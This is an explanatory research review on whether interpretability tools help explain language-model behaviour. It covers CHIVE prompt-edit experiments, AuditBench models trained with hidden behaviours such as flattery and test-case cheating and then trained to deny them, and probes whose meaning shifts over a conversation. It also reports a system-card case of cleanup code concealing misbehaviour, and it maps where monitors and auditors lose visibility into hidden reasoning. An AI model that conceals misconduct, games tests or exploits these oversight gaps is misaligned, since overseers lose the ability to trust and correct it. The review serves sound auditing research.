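In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma traced these steps correctly but then gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses (87%). When the parameters were named "a" and "b" instead, it made the mistake in one of 30 responses. With "upper" and "lower", it was wrong 57% of the time. Adding a comment that explained what the two numbers do barely helped, and the error rate was still 73%. The parameter names apparently influenced Gemma's answer more than the arithmetic did.

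An automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) found this case and ran the experiments. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real chatbot conversations.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of the responses. It writes a yes-or-no question for recognizing that behaviour.
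3. The investigator tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each one, the model under study answers 30 more times, and another model counts how often the behaviour appears.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the system drops the weak cases.

The explanations may be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues based the correct answers only on the measured effects of the edits. Each test item gives a behaviour, an edit and the claim that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. True claims came from edits that changed it by 50 points or more, and false claims from edits that changed it by 15 or less. The false claims are plausible because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying. The researchers removed vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results they couldn't reproduce,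 which left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

### Three tools and no improvement

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- **An activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about activations that it receives as input.
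- **A natural-language autoencoder** is a pair of models, one of which describes an activation in words while the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description.
- **A sparse autoencoder**, which Basu and colleagues also used, lists the features active in an activation, each with a short label for what tends to set it off.

All three had helped investigators in earlier tests on models with planted behaviours. The table gives the AUROC for the claims about Gemma, with two other predictors for comparison.

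| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and of positions read. At every setting, Opus's score with a tool was between 0.012 below and 0.004 above its score with the transcript alone. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

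When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, predictions from the transcript alone scored 0.87 overall, but only 0.78 on the claims where the predictor was unsure. That left room for improvement, but the tools didn't raise the score on those claims either.

### What the tools reported

The tools changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of the claims. In an earlier run, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma represented the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimated probability that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25.

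In another case, a user asked about the goals that Twitch streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as an unrelated tool's default setting, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions were full of references to famous streamers. Without the descriptions, the predictor had noticed that the name came from the default, but with them it concluded that the default didn't matter, and its estimate fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

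Most of the predictor's changed answers moved towards "the edit won't matter". With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did matter and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims. The predictor may have treated the lack of such a statement as evidence that there was no connection. Weaker clues were more common, but adding them to the prediction from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

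The activations may not contain the causal link, or the tools may fail to put it into words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) offers evidence for the second explanation. In two models of 7 and 12 billion parameters, a simple probe could detect from the activations whether a hint in the prompt had caused the answer. The autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a model that read them could recover little of this information. An activation oracle did no better, and neither did the logit lens, which lists the words a middle layer would predict if it were the last.

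The descriptions also lost details that were plain in the text. Denamganaï asked a model to pick the true account of a conversation from false ones that differed in one or two claims. Scores were scaled so that 0% was the result with mismatched evidence and 100% was a perfect result. A model reading the transcript scored 92% to 100%. With the descriptions, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. Training may explain this, because it rewards descriptions that let the second model rebuild the activation, whether or not they rule out similar but false accounts.

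Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built a version of the autoencoder that reads many layers and earlier positions and is trained with a reward for true claims. It did better than the original on most of their tests, but not at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. The results from Denamganaï's probe are evidence against this, at least for hints, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

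Bazzani and Mossing also found a case where the descriptions helped. Qwen3-8B was better at naming a blogger's age group, a book's period and a writer's native language when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, but Opus 4.8 did better still from the text alone. The benefit of the descriptions therefore depended on which model was reading the transcript. In the CHIVE test, the predictors were far more capable than the models they studied, but a developer investigating its own best model has no far more capable model to read the transcript.

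### How much the result shows

Doing well on this test is of no direct use, because anyone who can run a model can make the edit and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues accept this but argue that nearly any test with known answers will have the same drawback. If a tool doesn't help on such tests, there is little reason to trust it in cases that nobody can check.

They also point out that the behaviours were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which would suit the tools better. Users of these tools often want to know what a model represented rather than what it would have done otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues warn in a post about the study that timing still matters, because a reading taken after the act may show that the model recognizes its deception, not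 that it intended to deceive.

The selection of cases probably favoured the transcript. A model that read transcripts and edited prompts had found every cause in the test, so the test left out causes that such a model couldn't think of. The rules also excluded steering and patching, because a predictor that could intervene would come close to running the experiment. The result therefore applies only to reading activations. Nobody knows the highest possible score either, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

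Defenders of these tools often recommend them as a source of hypotheses, which an investigator can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause for a model's behaviour. In one, a model had replied in Russian to an English prompt because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for five guesses. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The test covered only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the published causes, which may have influenced their wording.

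Reading the transcript isn't reliable either, even when it contains reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, and it always picked *Phineas and Ferb*. Its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity but left out another cause, the show's position at the top of the list. When an edit moved the show to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

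### Training models to predict their own behaviour

The same experiments can also provide training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, on roughly 37,000 and 40,000 claims about their own behaviour, respectively. After one of its own responses, the model had to predict whether a given edit would have changed that response.

They then tested the models on hints, which the training hadn't targeted. In one set, users asked for a verdict on someone's conduct and gave their own opinion first. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. It did less well on exam questions with a hint, answering yes in 83% of the cases where the hint had mattered and 53% of those where it hadn't. Even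 after training, the larger model detected only 11% of the opinions and 45% of the exam hints that had mattered, though it almost never answered yes when they hadn't.

On new claims from CHIVE, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. To test whether they did this by using their own internal states, the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about each other. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did, and vice versa. The training had apparently taught them patterns in behaviour that another model could learn equally well.

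Once trained to explain themselves freely, the models gave explanations that helped weak readers predict the effects of edits. The same explanations misled strong readers, because they were specific and confident but often wrong.

### When researchers plant the cause

In other tests, researchers plant the cause themselves, so they know what it is. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The models learned the behaviour either from example conversations or from documents describing it, and were then trained not to admit to it. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the investigator, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, in 16 separate runs for each set of tools.

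With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all worked on text and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. With each of these tools, a second model wrote many varied inputs, and the investigator received all the replies. When the investigator had to write the varied inputs itself, the success rate stayed at about 35%.

The effect of the five internal tools depended on how the models had been trained:

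| Learned the behaviour from | Training against admitting it | Average change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The last group was hard for every method, and no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points there.

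Internal tools did help the investigator find some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In the easiest version, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the text tools led to 15 successful runs each. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who identified themselves as Anthropic researchers. None of the internal tools helped the investigator discover this, but it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with one of the text tools.

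Useful evidence didn't always lead the investigator to the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Steering a model towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a fairly small model, so a better one might get more out of the internal tools.

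Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on simpler secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a secret word, an encoded instruction in the prompt, or the user's gender while denying that they had this information. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret. When the researchers asked for the secret directly, the best text methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender. Internal methods also beat reading the replies, but by less. For the secret word, every method mostly failed. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without calling up its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations at that moment.

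On ordinary requests, where the model needed the secret to answer well, readings of its activations usually helped the guesser. The same readings gave little or no help when taken from the model before it was trained on the secret, so the evidence came from that training and not from the reading method itself.

Planted secrets can also make internal tools look better than they are. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. The secret then affected the activations so strongly that internal methods became unrealistically effective at revealing the secret word. Karvonen and colleagues offer a similar reason why their three tools had worked on planted behaviours but not on natural ones. A planted secret appears in the activations but not in the prompt, so an investigator can look for what doesn't belong. The words "max"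 and "min" were already in Gemma's prompt, so finding them in its activations didn't show that they had caused the error.

### A bias that the first text edit missed

An auditor can also change the activations instead of reading them. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used this to look for bias in simulated decisions about loans, criminal trials, university admissions and medical questions. The usual test changes the stated gender or race in the text and compares the results. They instead removed or neutralized any explicit statement, then steered the model along a direction for gender or race:

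*h*′ = *h* − ρ*v̂* + λ*v*

The term ρ*v̂* removes any signal the activation *h* already has along the direction, measured from a neutral reference point. The strength λ then runs from −1 (strongly masculine) to 1 (strongly feminine). For race, the two ends are white and Black. The bias score is the slope of the model's output against λ.

When Llama 3.1 8B judged 1,000 loan applicants, changing the stated gender from male to female made a bad-risk rating only 0.69 percentage points less likely, but the steering score was −5.11. In the criminal trials, the only evidence was a sentence the defendant had said in African American or mainstream English. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, convicted speakers of the two dialects at rates that differed by less than 3 points, but its steering score for race was about 20. Both methods found little bias on admissions and medical questions, so steering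 doesn't produce large scores everywhere.

The text and steering scores aren't on the same scale. The text score is a gap between two groups, while the steering score is the change for one unit of λ. One unit is a push as strong as the clearest gendered or racial language in a separate set of texts, so a larger steering score could just mean a stronger push.

Cyberey and colleagues therefore tested for gender bias by giving applicants first names from US birth records instead of stating their gender. With names given only to girls or only to boys, the gap for Llama grew to 4.26 points in the direction that steering had indicated. When they included more ambiguous names, it shrank to as little as 0.54. A finance model had appeared to rate women slightly *worse* when the text stated their gender, but tests with names and with steering both showed the reverse.

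They also repeated the steering with a direction computed from different texts, which gave −4.82 for Llama instead of −5.11. They then checked whether steering changed the influence of legitimate factors such as credit history. Steering changed the share of variation in the model's ratings explained by each main factor by at most 0.01. Adding names to the text changed it by up to 0.07, perhaps because a name suggests more than gender.

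Steering showed that the first text edit had been too weak, and a stronger text edit then confirmed the bias. The loan result is good evidence that internal tests can help auditors decide where to look, but it doesn't show a bias that text edits can't detect.

The trial result is much less secure. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often than white ones, Saul-7B by 14.7 points. Steering towards the Black end of the direction raised convictions in all four. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the models often assigned the dialect sentences to a different group from the one on the label. Models may also have learned to avoid open prejudice while still reacting to subtler cues, but the study didn't test this. A second steering direction for Saul-7B pointed the same way but gave a score of 4.6 instead of 20, so the size of the effect evidently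 depends on the choice of direction and layer.

### A direction can change its meaning

Steering and probing both assume that a direction stands for the same thing wherever an investigator uses it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this for truth. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and trained a probe to separate the true answers from the false ones. For each question *q*, the probe scores the true answer *a*⁺ and the false answer *a*⁻, and the differences add up to a margin:

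margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score. A positive margin means the probe mostly gets the answers right, and a negative margin means it mostly gets them backwards.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day", with two examples, reversed the margin. The probe might just have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day questions to the probe's training until it could identify true answers to both ordinary and opposite-day questions. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin hardly moved for questions about basic science but turned negative for questions about chakras. Gemma's own answers also changed, from 78% correct without the conversation to none correct after it.

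A conversation about whether the model was conscious had the same effect, both when Gemma had taken part in it and when the researchers replayed someone else's words. When they replayed an argument between two chatbots, one claiming to be conscious and one denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories, including one about a language model that becomes conscious, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representation follows the role a model is playing and needn't reflect a lasting change in the model's knowledge. The shift was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and small in one with 4 billion.

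The study tested only a few conversations, some of them extreme, and read the activations after the answer was already in the text. Still, the result suggests that an error probe trained on short prompts may be unreliable on a long transcript. Checking the probe on general facts partway through the conversation wouldn't reveal the problem, because only the answers related to the conversation reversed. Steering has the same weakness. In a separate experiment, steering along one direction changed the model's behaviour in opposite ways at different points in a conversation.

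### A successful edit may not locate the cause

Making a model truthful by changing the activations at one place in its network does not prove that the network handles truthfulness there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) presents a case where that inference fails. The experiment used Alpaca-7B, a small chat model with 1,024 attention heads, and questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier study, the researchers trained a probe on every head and picked the 16 whose activations best separated true answers from false ones.

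Editing these 16 heads often worked no better than editing 16 random ones when the researchers trained the best possible edit for each set. They trained each edit to make true answers more likely and false answers less likely, and at the chosen heads this worked about as well as retraining the whole model. In an earlier test, adding a standard steering vector to the chosen heads made the model more truthful while its answers stayed informative, but doing the same at random heads often had no noticeable effect. That vector came from the same activations as the probes, so it may have been a poor fit for the other heads.

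When 24 random heads were tried one at a time, five gave results as good as retraining. None of the five had stood out in the probe tests. Truthfulness can't be located in one head if several unrelated heads control it equally well.

A trained edit is powerful enough that it may teach the model something new wherever it is applied. Activations copied from another run are less likely to do this, since nobody has optimized them to produce the desired answer. But they can still mislead an investigator about where a mistake began. Text edits can too, since Canale and Soulis found that edits at different steps could rescue the same failed agent. If an edit to one attention head made a model write 1,776 instead of 1,766, it would show that the head can influence the product, but not that the mistake began there. As with agents, an investigator would also need to try edits elsewhere and test whether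 disturbing the suspected head causes the same mistake in runs that go right.

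## What this means for transparency

Researchers ran most of these experiments on models whose weights they could download, so they could edit any word and read any activation. People who depend on a model's output usually can't do either. Suppose a bank's language model recommends rejecting a loan application. The applicant may want to see what the model wrote, to know what caused the recommendation, or to contest it and have a mistake corrected. People call all of these transparency, but each needs a different method and kind of access.

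To see what the model wrote, the applicant only needs the transcript. It may also reveal an obvious mistake, such as a misread income.

Someone has to run experiments to find the cause. The bank can do simple ones by changing the income or age in the application and running the model many times on each version. An auditor with the weights can also experiment on the model's internal states. In the loan study by Cyberey and colleagues, steering pointed to a gender bias that their first text edit had barely shown.

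To contest the recommendation, the applicant needs someone who can correct the record and decide again. If the bank recorded an income of 14,000 instead of 41,000, it can fix the number and rerun the model without knowing anything about the activations. The model's developer needs to know the cause more than the applicant does, because the developer wants to prevent similar errors for everyone.

### What customers of closed models can see

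Banks and other customers usually reach a closed model through an API, an interface that their own software calls. None of the three large American providers returns the model's full reasoning this way. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers can get a summary written by a different model, and on recent models they have to ask for it. OpenAI also offers summaries on request, as does Google, according to its *Gemini thinking*. Anthropic's earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, but starting with Claude 4, customers got summaries and had to ask Anthropic's sales team for anything more.

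The table compares the three providers' current guides. Google's guides cover the Gemini 3 series but not Gemini 4.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | Never | Never | Never |
| Summary | On request for recent models | On request | On request |
| Editing text before earlier reasoning | Error or loss of that reasoning on the newest models | Loss of that reasoning from GPT-6.2 on | Checks only the signatures on tool calls in the current turn |
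| Prefilling the answer | Rejected from Claude 4.6 on | Not covered | Not covered |

A summary can help with debugging, and Google recommends reading it to understand failures. For a short calculation it may even show every step, as in Anthropic's example of finding a greatest common divisor. Summaries of longer reasoning are more of a problem, since one that reads "multiplies the two numbers, then subtracts 129" would leave out the line with 1,766. An investigator also can't resample from a sentence in a summary, because the model being studied never wrote it. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not work either, since several recent Claude models can refuse such requests.

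The main reason for these restrictions is to prevent distillation, or training one model on another's output. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that rivals could use the reasoning to copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is a serious concern, but the restrictions also affect a bank trying to explain a decision.

### Editing around hidden reasoning

The providers return the full reasoning in encrypted form. The customer's software sends it back with the next message so the model can use it again. A customer who edits the visible text can't edit the encrypted part to match.

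In the multiplication example, the model might reach 1,766 in its hidden reasoning and then repeat it in the answer. The customer can change the answer to 1,776, but the reasoning still contains 1,766. On most recent models, both stay in the context for the next turn. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic warned that changing the text after a block of reasoning would likely confuse the model and make its results worse.

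An edit earlier in the transcript can remove reasoning. Anthropic's newest models tie each block of reasoning to everything that came before it. If a customer changes the instructions, the tools or an earlier message, the reasoning after that point no longer matches. The API then returns an error or, if the customer has opted in, drops the reasoning and lets the model answer without it. The rule applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several other recent models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

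If an investigator changes one early message, keeps the rest of the conversation and gets a different answer, the cause may be the new wording or the absence of the model's earlier reasoning. For a fair comparison, the investigator would need to remove the same reasoning from the unedited conversation too. Anthropic lets customers leave out reasoning from earlier turns, but not in the middle of a turn that uses tools.

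An investigator can avoid this problem by rewinding, which means editing a message and having the model regenerate everything after it. The reasoning from before the edit remains valid, and the rest is new. The agent debugging tools described earlier work this way, so their method still suits closed models. But customers can't rewind to the middle of the reasoning, where Bogdan, Macar and their colleagues made their edits. They also can't write the start of a reply for a recent Claude model to continue, which Tsui's test of self-correction requires.

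They can still supply complete earlier replies. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* states that a conversation assembled from mixed sources is acceptable even if the model's turns contain no reasoning. In an example in OpenAI's guide, the developer writes two earlier messages for the model and then adds a user's request. A tester can put a wrong answer in an earlier turn and ask a follow-up question, but the model then starts a new turn, which may itself make it more likely to notice the mistake.

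From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI drops a model's reasoning if a customer inserts or changes something before it, but not if the customer only deletes whole items. Suppose an investigator deletes a user's remark that a professor favours answer B. Any reasoning the model wrote after reading the remark can stay in place. Macar and colleagues found that a hint can influence reasoning that never mentions it, so the remaining reasoning may still reflect the remark, and an unchanged answer wouldn't show that the remark had no effect.

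### What open weights add

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, can read its full reasoning, edit any part of it, write the start of its replies and record its activations. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that the company's hosted models don't provide the raw reasoning. Anyone editing a transcript still has to follow the model's usual format. For gpt-oss, software should drop earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer, so replaying a transcript with that reasoning left in would give the model an unfamiliar context.

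Outside researchers can record the internal states of open models. For their study of patient messages, Basu and colleagues chose Qwen 2.5 7B because it is public and has no access restrictions, and they recorded activations at all 28 of its layers. But an experiment on an open model doesn't explain a decision by the closed model that a bank or hospital uses. To investigate that decision, an outsider has to rely on the provider's own tests or persuade the provider to give more access.

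### Internal readings in model reports

When developers release a model, they often publish a *system card*, a report on how they tested it. Anthropic frequently uses readings of activations in its system cards, sometimes as evidence of what a model believed. Karvonen and colleagues quote a recent example: "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". Readers outside the company can't check this claim against the activations.

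How much a reading of the model's internal states adds depends on what the transcript already showed. If the code deleted the only record of a forbidden action, anyone who saw it would suspect concealment, and the internal reading would only support that suspicion. If the code looked like routine tidying, the internal reading would be the main evidence of concealment, and the claim would need a further test, such as the steering that Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

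Karvonen and colleagues point out that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone. They recommend that future investigations separate what was visible in the transcript from what only the tool revealed. One simple way would be to have someone write down a conclusion from the transcript before seeing any readings. Agreement between that conclusion and the readings has some value, but readers of the system card should know that the readings weren't the only evidence.

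They also suggest that internal readings may be more informative in system cards than in their CHIVE experiment, where these tools didn't improve predictions. Investigators can concentrate on cases where a tool reports something unusually specific or surprising. But anyone who looks through enough readings will find some that seem striking by chance, so a system card that cites a striking reading should also report how many readings the investigators examined.

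### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems that assess whether people qualify for credit as high-risk. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The organization that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In the loan example, that organization is the bank, which may have seen only a summary of the model's reasoning. But the bank can change facts in the application and see which ones alter the recommendation, so it can give a useful explanation without reading the model's activations.

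Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, which includes detecting and addressing "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Basu and colleagues argue that such rules are based on the assumption that interpretability lets people correct errors as well as detect them. Their study is evidence against that assumption. Their probe detected hazards well, but steering left most of the missed hazards uncorrected. They want regulators to require evidence that a tool helps people both detect and correct errors.

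That would be a sensible requirement, but the law depends less on repairing the model than Basu and colleagues suggest. Article 14 also requires that overseers can ignore, override or reverse the system's output, or stop the system. A nurse who receives a warning about a patient's message can phone the patient, even if nobody can make the model write a better reply. Basu and colleagues themselves propose using a probe to flag likely errors for a person to review.

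Suppose 60 of 1,000 messages describe a hazard, the same share as in the study's real patient messages. A probe that flags 95% of the hazards and 5% of the harmless messages would send 104 messages to a nurse, and 57 of them would be hazards. The 95% and 5% are invented, and the study's probe may do worse on new patients because it may have partly learned to tell where a message came from. Still, a good detector could make oversight much easier without correcting the model.

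This works because the nurse knows what to do and has time to do it. When an agent has already sent an email or deleted a file, overriding its output comes too late. And if nobody knows the right answer to a hard technical question, a warning can stop people from relying on the model's answer, but they still won't have a correct one.

The European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself since August 2026. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. Developers who sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice make further commitments for models that could pose large-scale risks. They agree to give independent evaluators access to these models' chains of thought, where they exist, and to the versions with the fewest safety measures. That is more access than customers get, but it still falls short of the white-box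 access that Casper and colleagues wanted for auditors.

### Keeping a record of edits

An edited transcript can look just like an original. If someone corrects 1,766 to 1,776, a later reader will think the model multiplied correctly. A mistake planted for an experiment can also look like the model's own. The model probably won't mention the change, since the models that Wang and colleagues tested almost never mentioned a replaced reply unless asked.

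The same can happen with actions. Gemini 3 normally attaches an encrypted signature to its tool calls. Google's *Thought signatures* gives developers a dummy signature for inserting calls that the model didn't make, for example when they move a conversation from another model. Google strongly discourages this, but sometimes there is no alternative. Without a separate note, a later reader could believe that Gemini chose to make the inserted calls.

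Logging every intervention solves much of this problem. *Agent Intervention* describes how the UK AI Security Institute does this in Inspect, its software for testing AI systems. A person can interrupt a running agent and send it a message. The agent receives this as a user message, but the log labels it as coming from the operator and records the interruption as a separate entry. If the interruption cuts off a tool call, Inspect adds a result marked "cancelled", so a reader can see that the tool didn't fail on its own.

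These features cover messages that someone adds to a run. When an investigator rewrites an earlier message, the log should also keep the original wording, the new wording, who made the change and why. It should keep the original continuation too, so that readers can see what the edit changed. These notes must stay out of the text that the model reads. Wang and colleagues found that tags their software left behind changed Claude Opus 4.5's judgments about who had written a message.

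With closed models, the log also has to record what happened to the hidden reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI both list the dropped reasoning in the API's response, so the investigator's software can save that list. Removing private information takes more care. If a customer deletes a password from a saved conversation, Anthropic says to also remove all the reasoning after the point where the password first appeared, because the encrypted reasoning may repeat it.

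An outside auditor may be unable to reproduce a run even with a complete log. On four recent Claude models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse it. Anthropic introduced this restriction partly to protect private information in leaked transcripts. If an auditor sends the same conversation from another account, the API drops the reasoning without returning an error, and the model answers without it. The auditor may then get a different answer even though the visible text is identical. To test the original run, the auditor would need to have the customer repeat it from the original account.
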